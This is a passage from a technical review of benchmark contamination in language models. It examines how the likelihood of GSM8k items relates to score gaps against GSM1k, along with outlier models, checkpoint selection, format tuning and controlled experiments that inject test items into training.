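| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.2 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
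| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 9.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Python | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | −2.2 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL is the most extreme case. It scored 19% on GSM8k with the standard prompt and 76% with the alternative prompt. A change of wording doesn't improve a model's arithmetic that much, so the standard prompt probably led it to write answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Its gap of −3.1 points is therefore almost useless as evidence about overfitting, but it may well be one of the points in the correlation.

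In May, Zhang and colleagues noted that the alternative prompt reduced the gap by about one point on average. They suggested that GSM8k examples in the prompt might make a model more likely to draw on memorized material. For the November version, they retested the most overfit families with GSM8k examples written in the alternative format. Even the choice of examples changed the results considerably. They also tried the standard prompt with one to ten examples, and the models still did worse on GSM1k in almost every case.

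### How far the noise weakens the correlation

Random error in a measurement makes its correlation with anything else look weaker. The usual correction is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

where the reliability is the share of the variance between models that comes from real differences and not from error.

By a rough estimate from the November results table, even a perfect predictor of the true score gap would have a correlation of only about 0.67 with the measured gap. The measured gaps of the 47 open models have a variance of 5.4 squared percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 2.9, which leaves 2.4 for real differences (the figures are rounded). The reliability, which is the share of variance due to real differences, is therefore 0.45, and its square root gives the limit of 0.67.

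The correlation between the gaps under the two prompts gives a second estimate of the gaps' reliability. It would be 1 if both prompts measured the same thing without error, but across the 47 models it is only 0.28, or 0.45 without DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL.

A reliability between 0.28 and 0.45 would mean that the observed 0.36 reflects a true correlation somewhere between 0.54 and 0.68. So noise may be hiding a good part of the link, but this rests on several assumptions:

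- The models in the correlation have gaps about as varied as those of all 47 open models.
- The errors have nothing to do with likelihood.
- Sampling errors are independent between models. In reality every model answered the same questions, so some of the error shifts all gaps together and does no harm to the correlation. This makes the first estimate of the reliability too low.
- The two prompts measure the same underlying gap. If GSM8k examples do bring out memorized material, some of the disagreement between the prompts is real and not noise.
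- A correction designed for Pearson's r also works, roughly, for a rank correlation.

The correction scales up the confidence interval along with the estimate, so it doesn't add any evidence that the link exists. With a reliability of 0.45, the interval of 0.04 to 0.6 becomes about 0.06 to 0.9.

Random error in the measured gap scatters the points around the line but doesn't change the slope on average, so the prediction remains 2 points of gap for each 0.1 of likelihood. Measuring the gap more precisely would strengthen the correlation and make the predictions more accurate, but it wouldn't make the predicted gaps larger.

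### Models from the same family

The p-value and confidence interval treat every model as a separate observation, but many of these models are closely related. Llama 2 and the models that started from it (CodeLlama, Xwin-Math and Phind's coding model) make up 18 of the 47 open models. Another 8 are Mistral models or, like Math-Shepherd, started from one. The 47 models come from only ten separate starting points, and five of those account for 40 models.

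Models built on the same base model share its training data. If a copy of GSM8k leaked into Llama 2's training data, every model built on Llama 2 would be affected. Those models would also share anything else from Llama 2 that affected both likelihood and score gap. Eighteen models built on the same base model therefore provide less information than eighteen unrelated ones.

A correlation of 0.36 has a p-value below 0.05 only with at least 31 independent models. If similarities within model families reduce the information in the 37 models to that of 30, the correlation is no longer significant at that level. With the equivalent of 20 independent models, the p-value would be about 0.12.

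However, models in the same family can differ widely in likelihood. The two versions of Mixtral-8x22B, for example, are at opposite ends of the range. The effective number of observations is probably well above ten, but nobody has published an estimate. Researchers with the underlying data could make one by resampling whole families instead of single models, or by checking whether likelihood predicts the gap within each family.

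### The missing closed models

Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide the token probabilities needed to calculate likelihoods, so the correlation covers open models only.

The 16 closed models in the November table have an average score gap of 0.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the open models. Three closed models have gaps above 2 points (Cohere's Command, Mistral Medium and Mistral Small), and the other thirteen range from −3.8 to 0.9.

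If GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave the GSM8k problems a high likelihood, as strong models tend to, including them would weaken the correlation because their gaps are small. But chat tuning can lower likelihoods, so this is only a guess. The finding is little help in interpreting the likelihoods of the strongest models, even if a company published them.

The open models are not a random sample either, because Zhang and colleagues chose them mainly for popularity and added some lesser-known ones from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Many of the added models did substantially worse on GSM1k. Selecting models for high benchmark scores will bring in more overfit models than selecting them another way, and the strength of a correlation depends on how much the models vary.

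### A comparison with GSM1k's own likelihood

Raw likelihood reflects both memorization and general skill at predicting text, so a correlation with the score gap could come from either. In an appendix to the May version, Zhang and colleagues also plotted each model's likelihood of generating GSM1k against its score gap and found "almost no correlation", which they attribute to GSM1k being new and absent from the internet. The November version includes likelihoods only for GSM8k.

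If general skill at predicting word problems explained the correlation, a model's likelihood of generating GSM1k items should have predicted the score gap about as well as its likelihood of generating GSM8k items did. It predicted the gap less well, which suggests that something specific to GSM8k matters. That could be memorized test items or familiarity with GSM8k's style from the public training problems.

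The control would be more convincing if Zhang and colleagues had reported a correlation coefficient for the GSM1k plot. With about 46 models, even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true one of nearly 0.3. They also used the May score gaps, many of which later shrank. The most direct test would correlate the score gap with the difference between the two likelihoods. The appendix includes a plot of that difference but no statistic, and both plots are missing from the November version.

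### Repeats on other tests

The evidence for the correlation comes from one pair of tests, an original and its fresh replica, in one subject. No one appears to have published a repeat with another pair.

A replication would need more models than Zhang and colleagues probably had. If the true correlation is 0.36, a study with 37 independent models would find a significant result only about 60% of the time, so a single null result would be weak evidence against the correlation. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 58 independent models, or more if many came from the same families.

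## Models that break the pattern, and causes other than leaked items

Zhang and colleagues identify five models that lie far from the trend: two versions of Mixtral-8x22B, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, and the two Llemma models. Because of these outliers, they doubt that leaked test items fully explain the score gaps. They suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose the final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) by its benchmark score.

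### Mixtral-8x22B: opposite likelihoods, similar gaps

Mixtral-8x22B and its chat-tuned version, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, are at the bottom and top of the likelihood range, yet their score gaps are almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. With the alternative prompt the gaps are 0.2 and 0.8, so neither model is clearly overfit.

The Instruct version started as a copy of the base version, including anything the base version had learned from leaked test items. Chat tuning then moved its likelihood of generating the test items from one end of the range to the other but hardly changed the gap between its GSM8k and GSM1k scores. Tuning data with many word problems could have this effect, since it would make both GSM8k and GSM1k text more likely.

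The original Mixtral-8x22B's likelihood is surprisingly low, because stronger models usually predict text better. It is one of the largest open models in the study and solved 77% of GSM8k, while Llama 2 7B solved 14%, yet it is at the bottom of the likelihood ranking. A measurement fault could explain this, for instance if the software left out a marker that the model expects at the start of a text. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. If there was such a fault, the pair is less puzzling, because only the Instruct version's likelihood would be meaningful.

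Both gaps are close to the open models' average of 2.6 points, so the pair adds almost no variation in gap but a lot in likelihood, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The effect on a rank correlation is limited, because a model with an extremely low likelihood is still only ranked last.

### Math-Shepherd: a large gap and a low likelihood

Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL has the second-largest gap in the November results, 7.2 points, and the alternative prompt barely changes it (7.4). The model's likelihood of generating the test questions is relatively low, but it should be unusually high if the model had memorized them.

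Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, explain how they trained the model. They started from Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, and trained it on MetaMATH, a collection that expands GSM8k's training problems into a much larger set. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that scored each step of a solution. They built the reward model's training data as follows:

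1. They trained two models on the GSM8k and MATH training problems, and had each write 15 solutions to every problem.
2. Another model continued each solution eight times from every step. A step counted as good if at least one continuation reached the right answer.
3. The reward model learned from the labelled steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8k problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

Mistral 7B then practised on the MetaMATH questions and received a reward after each step. This raised its GSM8k accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%.

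Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because the reward model leaked information about correct reasoning for GSM8k, even if the problems themselves never appeared in the data. They did not test this. If they mean the test problems, the training procedure gives the idea little support, because Shao and colleagues generated the reward data from training problems and used the test set for evaluation. Test solutions could have reached the reward model only by some other route, such as the original training of Mistral 7B, which the reward model was also based on.

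The procedure does show that the model trained heavily on GSM8k's training problems, which supplied much of MetaMATH and appeared again in the reward data and in the reinforcement learning. The same project produced GSM8k's training and test problems, so the two sets probably share recurring plots, phrasings and traps. A model trained heavily on the training set could therefore improve slightly more on the test set than on GSM1k without seeing any test items, though this is also a hypothesis.

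The low likelihood is easier to explain, because reinforcement learning rewards correct steps and does not train the model to predict the wording of questions. Math-Shepherd's solutions also number their steps, which GSM8k's do not, so the training may have made GSM8k's notation less likely. Training can make a model better at solving a set of problems without making it better at predicting their text, and measuring likelihood will not reveal a gap caused this way.

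Zhang and colleagues did not test the model's intermediate version, which had trained on MetaMATH but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. If that version already had a gap of about 7 points, the reward model could not be the cause.

### Llemma: a high likelihood and little gap

Llemma is a pair of open models for mathematics, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, further trained Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained on program code, on Proof-Pile-2. This public collection of 55 billion tokens contains scientific papers (29 billion), mathematical web pages (15 billion) and mathematical code (11 billion). *Llemma* describes the resulting models as "not tuned for a particular task".

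After the training, the smaller model solved 36.4% of GSM8k, up from 10.5% for the Code Llama model it started from. The larger model improved from 29.6% to 51.5%. Scores also rose on competition problems, university science questions and the SAT.

The training data is public and contains several GSM8k problems. Zhang and colleagues still found little overfitting in either model, though they show this only in a scatter plot and leave Llemma out of their results table. Azerbayev and colleagues similarly found no clear link between accuracy on MATH problems and whether those problems share a run of 30 words or symbols with the training data.

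A few leaked problems can raise a model's score only slightly. If ten of GSM8k's 1,319 test problems leaked, Llemma 34B would have solved about half of them anyway, so the leak could add at most about five correct answers, or roughly 0.4 points.

The leak can't explain the high likelihood either. Even if it raised the log-likelihood of each of the ten problems by an enormous 0.3 per character, the average over the whole test would rise by only 0.002. Llemma probably gives GSM8k a high likelihood because it was trained on so much mathematics.

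Llemma and Math-Shepherd were both developed to improve a general model's mathematics. Llemma was trained on many kinds of papers, web pages and code and shows little gap, while Math-Shepherd was trained intensively on material derived from GSM8k and has one of the largest gaps in the study. This suggests that how closely the training data follows GSM8k matters more than how much mathematics it contains, although two cases can't establish that.

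### Four causes and what each one predicts

The outliers suggest several possible causes of a high likelihood or a large gap. The table lists the effect each cause should have on its own. These predictions are based on how the causes work, and most have not been tested directly.

| Cause | Likelihood of original items | Likelihood of fresh items | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | Higher, if the leak includes the text that researchers measure | Little change | Positive if many items leaked, near zero if only a few did |
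| Data derived from the benchmark's training split | Higher | Higher, perhaps by slightly less | Zero to moderately positive |
| Broad practice on similar problems | Higher | Higher by about as much | About zero |
| Choosing checkpoints by benchmark score | Little change | Little change | Slightly positive |

Three of the four causes raise the likelihood of the original items, so a high raw likelihood is weak evidence for any one of them. The difference between the likelihoods of the original and fresh items should be clearly positive after a large leak and close to zero after broad practice. Training on data derived from the training split could be hard to distinguish from a modest leak, because both could produce a small difference in likelihood and a small score drop.

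Llemma matches the row for broad practice. Math-Shepherd's training matches the row for derived data, but its low likelihood of generating test items does not, probably because of the reinforcement learning. The Mixtral pair does not match any row well.

The distinction between leaked items and training examples is older than GSM1k. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, separate test data contamination, in which a model's training data includes the test examples, from task contamination, in which it includes training examples for the same task. They were examining claims that models could do tasks after seeing few or no examples. Across 12 models and 16 classification datasets, a model was more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer if the dataset was published before the model's training data was collected.

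Training on GSM8k's training problems is legitimate, but it affects what the score means. A model that has practised on thousands of them may be no better at arithmetic in other settings than a lower-scoring model that has not.

### Why benchmark-format tuning leaves no gap

Because GSM1k copies GSM8k's format, training that makes a model better at this kind of problem should raise both scores.

Suppose a model solves 50% of GSM8k and 50% of GSM1k. Its developer then trains it on thousands of new problems in the same format, and it solves 70% of each. The training has added 20 points to its GSM8k score, perhaps without improving its mathematics anywhere else. Comparing the two scores can't reveal this, because the gap between them is zero before and after the training.

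A positive gap is thus a sign of something narrower than tuning for the format, namely an advantage on GSM8k's own problems that does not carry over to new problems of the same kind. Possible causes include leaked items, familiarity with the habits of GSM8k's writers, selection by GSM8k score, and a slight difference in difficulty between the tests.

A small gap does not rule out format tuning. GPT-4o's gap of 0.2 points shows that its skill at GSM8k problems extends to GSM1k problems, but it is no evidence of how many grade school word problems OpenAI used in training.

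This also limits one explanation that Zhang and colleagues propose. If developers collect problems similar to GSM8k's, those problems will usually be similar to GSM1k's too, so they can cause overfitting only if they resemble GSM8k's more closely than GSM1k's.

The November results allow a rough check because they include four models tuned for mathematics (Math-Shepherd and the three Xwin-Math models) and the general models they started from.

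| Starting model | Tuned model | Gain on GSM8k (points) | Gain on GSM1k (points) | Score gap before | Score gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Math-Shepherd | 43.5 | 39.0 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Xwin-Math 7B | 41.1 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Xwin-Math 13B | 42.4 | 35.0 | −1.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Xwin-Math 70B | 25.4 | 22.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Between 83% and 91% of each gain on GSM8k also appears on GSM1k. The score gap reflects only the remainder, so a tuning effect of 40 points can produce a gap of only 6 or 7 points.

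The gap widened in all four cases, and also under the alternative prompt, by 1.8 to 6.3 points. Tuning for mathematics seems to raise scores a lot on both tests and slightly more on GSM8k. The tuning data might have included test items, so the results don't show what causes the extra gain on GSM8k. Some of the widening may also be an artefact. If GSM1k is slightly harder, that will lower the score of a model that solves half the problems more than the score of one that solves 12%.

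Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe the general problem in a classification of five kinds of contamination. In what they call distributional contamination, the test items are new and secret, but the training data contains so many problems of the same pattern that the model can bypass the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure. Keeping the test private doesn't help, and they argue that this kind "leaves no inflation signal". (Their use of the word contamination is much wider than the presence of test items in the training data.)

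One recommended test is to change the problems in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who can do the reasoning, such as using new names or numbers or adding an irrelevant sentence. If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the model may depend on the pattern of the original problems. A fresh replica such as GSM1k can't test for this because its makers tried to keep the pattern the same.

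### How much checkpoint selection can add

A developer who saves many checkpoints and releases the one with the best GSM8k score will tend to pick one that happened to do well on those particular questions. That advantage won't carry over to GSM1k, so the released model will have a positive gap even if no test item was in its training data.

We can work out how large this effect might be. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that are equally good, each able to solve half of all problems of this kind. On a test of n questions, the score of a checkpoint with true accuracy p has a standard error of

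√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,319, the standard error is 1.38 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint's score will be too high by about 1.54 × 1.38, or 2.1 points. This is close to the maximum for ten checkpoints, because the standard error is largest at 50% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the expected overestimate is 1.3 points.

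The true effect is probably smaller, because checkpoints from the same training run tend to solve the same problems. An easy set of questions that raises all ten scores equally doesn't change which checkpoint scores highest. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For two checkpoints that each solve half the problems and disagree on 10% of them, ρ is 0.8.

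| Number of checkpoints | Expected gain, independent errors (points) | Expected gain, ρ = 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The gain also shrinks if some checkpoints really are better than others, because the developer is then choosing partly on ability, which raises scores on GSM1k too.

Selection alone can't plausibly explain gaps of 7 or 8 points, such as those of Math-Shepherd and Yi-6B-Chat, but it could account for much of a gap of 1 or 2 points. It would also weaken the link between likelihood and the gap. Neighbouring checkpoints assign nearly the same probabilities to text, so choosing the luckiest one widens the gap without changing the likelihood much.

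The calculation covers only luck. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between mixtures of training data, and the effect could be larger there. If one mixture happens to contain leaked test items, a model trained on it will tend to score higher, and the developer may choose that mixture without knowing why the score was higher.

### How large the effect of format tuning can be

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the tuning that a score gap can't detect. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, as distinct from training on its test items. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

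They give several examples from developers' own reports:

- Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instructions and responses in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.
- StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering.
- The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by running extensive trials on benchmarks.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic version of this practice, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Ranking every document would take too much computing, so the researchers train a simple classifier to recognize documents that rank in the top 10%. They apply it to the whole collection and by default keep the top-scoring tenth of the text. The method selects text that resembles the benchmark and doesn't need any test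 items in the training data.

To measure how much such practices matter, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (models without chat tuning), with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, when reports of these practices became common, and fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, and C is the amount of computation used in pretraining. Below a threshold c, a model is assumed to score no better than chance (r). Above it, accuracy is assumed to rise linearly with log C, with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. The goal is to estimate θ, the average advantage of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation.

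On GSM8k, θ was 19 points. On MMLU it was 7.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which for GSM8k was about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions, and tested them all again. The newer models' advantage fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both benchmarks. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

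As a check using only the older models, they fine-tuned copies of those pretrained with at least as much computation as the smallest newer model. At equal computation, the fine-tuned copies beat the untuned older models by 22 points on GSM8k and 9 on MMLU, slightly larger gaps than those between newer and older models. When both groups received further training on the task, the difference dropped to 0.6 points. Training on the task is therefore enough to create an advantage as large as the newer models had, and giving all the models the same training nearly removes it.

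Leaked items could in principle have produced the newer models' original advantage too. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC and HellaSwag in the style of MMLU, which lists the options and asks the model to choose one. ARC and HellaSwag usually work by comparing the likelihoods of the possible answers, and the researchers also converted MMLU to that format.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage, comparing likelihoods (points) | Newer models' advantage, multiple choice (points) |
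|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |

The questions were the same in both columns and only the format changed. If newer models had done better because they remembered the questions, they should have had some advantage in both formats. A model might recall MMLU answers only in multiple-choice form because leaked copies are in that form, but this doesn't explain why newer models had a large advantage on ARC and HellaSwag only after the rewrite.

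This is good evidence that format tuning matters more than leaked items for MMLU. The evidence for GSM8k is less direct, because it had no equivalent test. The practice material also included MetaMathQA, which Math-Shepherd trained on and which is partly derived from GSM8k's training problems. The 22 points may therefore include some of the GSM8k-specific advantage that Math-Shepherd shows, as well as general skill with the format.

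The nearly equal scores after fine-tuning suggest that newer models had no large advantage from memorized GSM8k items, but don't rule out a small one. The open models that Zhang and colleagues tested have an average score gap of only 2.6 points, and a difference of a point or two between two groups of models could easily go unnoticed. Older models might have memorized items as well. The two findings are compatible, since format tuning can add around 20 points on GSM8k while something specific to its items adds 2 or 3.

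### Later work on training before testing

Giving every model the same practice before a test is known as train-before-test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) report that a follow-up study from 2026 found that model rankings often differ between related benchmarks, and that fine-tuning all the models first makes the rankings agree more.

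The method's results can depend on which practice material is chosen. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

In March 2026 they published a version that replaces the practice material with two stages of reinforcement learning. The model first practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the expected form of a response. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers, writing several responses to each and receiving a reward when a response agrees with the majority. Changing the initial problem altered accuracy by less than a point.

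Wang and Heckel applied this two-stage procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a range of models that other groups had built by training it further for reasoning. On the published figures, those models beat the original by 27 points on average. After every model had gone through both stages, the difference almost disappeared. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model and kept its advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

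The method trains on the test questions, so it might overfit them. To check, Wang and Heckel randomly split MATH-500 into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other. Models scored nearly the same on both halves.

This check can't detect items that leaked earlier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of MATH-500's problems word for word from their openings, so it had probably seen problems from both halves. Practice might have helped it recall solutions it already knew, so part of its recovery could be memory rather than reasoning. The same pattern appears on other benchmarks and in Llama models, so recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but MATH-500 is poorly suited to distinguishing recall from reasoning.

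Neither study reports results on GSM1k. If all models were first trained heavily on the same GSM8k training problems, they should be about equally familiar with the benchmark's format and its writers' habits. Differences in the gap between their GSM8k and GSM1k scores would then be better evidence of leaked test items than the gaps in the existing results.

### Two readings of the correlation

Zhang and colleagues interpret the link between likelihood and score gap as a sign that models have partly memorized GSM8k. This is the most direct explanation, because memorizing test items would raise both quantities, and the likelihood of GSM1k, which no model could have memorized at the time, showed almost no correlation with the gap. The outliers don't refute this explanation, since a correlation allows for exceptions, Llemma's leak was too small to matter, and Math-Shepherd may have gained its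 advantage in a way that likelihood doesn't measure.

On the other reading, the correlation arises because some developers put much more effort into GSM8k than others. They look for data that resembles it, train on material derived from its training problems, and choose data mixtures and checkpoints by their GSM8k scores. This effort is likely to bring in test items by accident. For example, a filter that selects pages similar to GSM8k problems will give a very high rank to a page that quotes a test problem, unless the developer removes such pages first. A high likelihood would then be a sign that the developer tuned hard for the benchmark, and the leaked items might cause only part of the gap.

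Format tuning alone can't support this second reading, because it raises both scores equally. Some other cause must favour GSM8k's problems over GSM1k's, and the obvious candidates are derived data and selection by score. The widening gaps of the four models tuned for mathematics are consistent with this reading, but also with a leak in the tuning data.

The explanations predict different results on individual problems. If memorized test items cause the gap, an overfit model's extra correct answers should be concentrated on problems to which it assigns an unusually high likelihood compared with other models. If derived data or selection causes the gap, the extra correct answers should extend to problems that show no sign of memorization. Zhang and colleagues report only averages over the whole test. Anyone can run the problem-level comparison on the open models, but a single problem's likelihood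 is a noisy sign of memorization, so detecting a difference would take many problems and several overfit models.

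## Experiments that put test items into training on purpose

Comparing released models can narrow down the cause of a score gap but can't establish it, because leaked items, derived data and checkpoint selection may all have affected the same model.

A controlled contamination experiment removes this ambiguity. Researchers add randomly chosen test items to a model's training data and keep the rest out. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the exposure or from chance. Other researchers train two copies of a model on data that differ only in the added items. Both designs let researchers compare likelihoods, accuracy on the original items, and accuracy on rewritten or new ones.

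If leaked test items explain the correlation that Zhang and colleagues found, training on those items must make the model more likely to generate them, and the memorized text must help the model answer them more than it helps with fresh problems.

### From exposure to likelihood

For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that gives the best model for a fixed computing budget.

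To see how exposure changed the likelihood of the solutions, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this curve for each number of copies:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

L is the loss (the average negative log-likelihood per token), C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is the floor that the loss approaches as computation grows without limit. E was 3.594 with no copies of the test in training and 0.035 with 316 copies. Almost every model trained on at least one copy had a loss below 3.594, so on the fitted curve, no amount of training without the test would make the solutions as likely as they were for those models.

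The floor is extrapolated from very small models trained on general web text, so it shouldn't be taken literally. Some of the drop in loss may also come from learning the style of the solutions, since one copy of the test set contains 5,000 of them in the same notation. The comparison has no held-out MATH problems to rule this out. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their result may conflict with earlier work, which called word-for-word memorization after a single exposure an illusion.

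In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random places in the training text, 4, 12, 32 or 144 times each. They held out another 10,000 questions from the same benchmarks. They also removed near-duplicates, because every benchmark contained questions that repeated or answered one another. The inserted and held-out questions share the benchmarks' style, so a difference in loss between them reflects memorization.

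In a model with 124 million parameters, that difference rose sharply while the questions were in the training text and shrank as training continued on new text. Training on an item raises its likelihood by an amount that depends on how often the item appeared and how much other text the model trained on afterward.

### From likelihood to a correct answer

Schaeffer and colleagues found that it took many more copies of the test to raise accuracy than to raise likelihood. Models trained on up to 10 copies solved hardly any more problems than models trained on none, but accuracy jumped at about 100 copies. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest model's. An accidental leak would rarely make up close to that much of the training text. Larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same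 number of copies.

The delay makes sense because these models were too weak to solve the problems by reasoning and had to reproduce a whole solution from memory. If a model samples each token according to its probabilities and gives every token of a memorized solution a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce a 100-token solution exactly 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. With a probability of 0.999 per token, the figures are 90% and 67%. The likelihood can therefore improve a lot before the model gets many more answers right.

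In practice the loss falls along a memorized solution, because each correct token makes the next one easier to recall. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as E + A·t^(−α), which gives the following chance of producing a solution of T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − (A/(1 − α))(T^(1−α) − 1))

If E is clearly above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length, so the model almost never finishes a long solution. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the model becomes certain faster than errors accumulate, so it can finish even very long solutions.

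The effect of length also depended on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its probabilities unchanged. When the largest model had trained on 316 copies of the test items, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut its accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. At low temperatures, length made almost no difference to the accuracy of heavily contaminated models.

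Multiple-choice tests need far fewer copies, as the results of Bordt and colleagues show:

| Model size | Held-out questions (%) | 4 copies (%) | 12 copies (%) | 32 copies (%) | 144 copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

These tests only compare the likelihoods of the possible answers, so a small rise in the likelihood of the right one can change the result. GSM8k requires a written answer and should behave more like MATH in this respect, although its solutions are fairly short and a model with some arithmetic skill doesn't need to recall every word.

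### Storing an item without using it

The distinction between remembering a test item and benefiting from it goes back to *Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022). Magar and Schwartz trained BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with sentences from a sentiment test, each followed by its correct label. They then fine-tuned the model on the test's ordinary training examples.

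They measured storage by hiding the label and checking how much more often the model filled it in correctly for sentences it had seen than for sentences it hadn't. They measured use as the difference in accuracy between the same two groups after fine-tuning. With 200 copies of the test in the training data, storage reached 60 percentage points and use reached almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, storage was 15 points and use was less than 1.

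Timing also affected storage and test performance differently. Sentences that appeared late in training were clearly stored but gave no advantage in the final test. Sentences that appeared early gave an advantage of up to 17 points, more than the storage measure could account for. A model can evidently store an item without using it, and use an item in a way that a simple memory test misses.

A more recent experiment failed for a related reason. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B, a small chat model, on 100 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test. The loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16, as expected. But accuracy on those questions dropped from 46% to 28%, while accuracy on 100 questions left out of training rose from 40% to 44%.

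The leaked records listed the options and ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A." The scoring program never showed the model a list of options, and instead measured how likely the text of each option was as a continuation of the question. The model had learned to favour whichever option came first in the list rather than the correct text, and it preferred the first option on 68% of the leaked questions.

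Opoku and Banahene then leaked each question with the text of its correct answer but not the answer's letter, and accuracy on the leaked questions rose from 46% to 100%. This second attempt broke their advance commitment to run no more ARC studies whatever the result, and they suggest that sceptical readers discount it. The difference between the two attempts is still hard to explain by anything other than the format of the leak, because the model, the questions and the training schedule stayed the same.

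In the first attempt, the model became much more likely to generate the training text, but its score fell. Likelihood measured on leaked text therefore predicts accuracy only if the test requires the answer in a form that the leaked text provides.

### How leaked items fade and come back

Magar and Schwartz trained on at most 600 million tokens. Bordt and colleagues trained for much longer and found that leaked items can lose all their effect. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies gave an advantage of 18 points after training on twice the compute-optimal amount of text. At 15 times the compute-optimal amount, about 37 billion tokens, the advantage was within the margin of error. Even the effect of 144 copies could vanish once training went beyond five times the compute-optimal amount.

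Bordt and colleagues found the same in a larger model, a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B. Showing it several benchmarks four times raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing normal training for 13% of the remaining time removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points. Items that recurred throughout training had a more lasting effect than items concentrated in one stage, even the final one.

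Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar dilution when they trained their models on up to 16 times the usual amount of fresh text. The extra training made the MATH solutions more likely for models trained on few or no copies of them and less likely for models trained on many. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the smallest model but at only one copy for a model with 93 million parameters.

These results suggested that an early leak might have little effect on modern models, which train on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) complicate that conclusion in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued training four models, two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8k test set. The other version trained without them. The contaminated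 version's GSM8k score rose sharply at first, but by the end of training its advantage was close to zero.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on GSM8k's legitimate training problems, and the contaminated version's advantage came back. They tried both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, and reinforcement learning. With one exception, the contaminated version ended up more than 2 points ahead, and the largest difference was about 4 points. Training on the test items had apparently left an effect that the model's score did not show before this further training.

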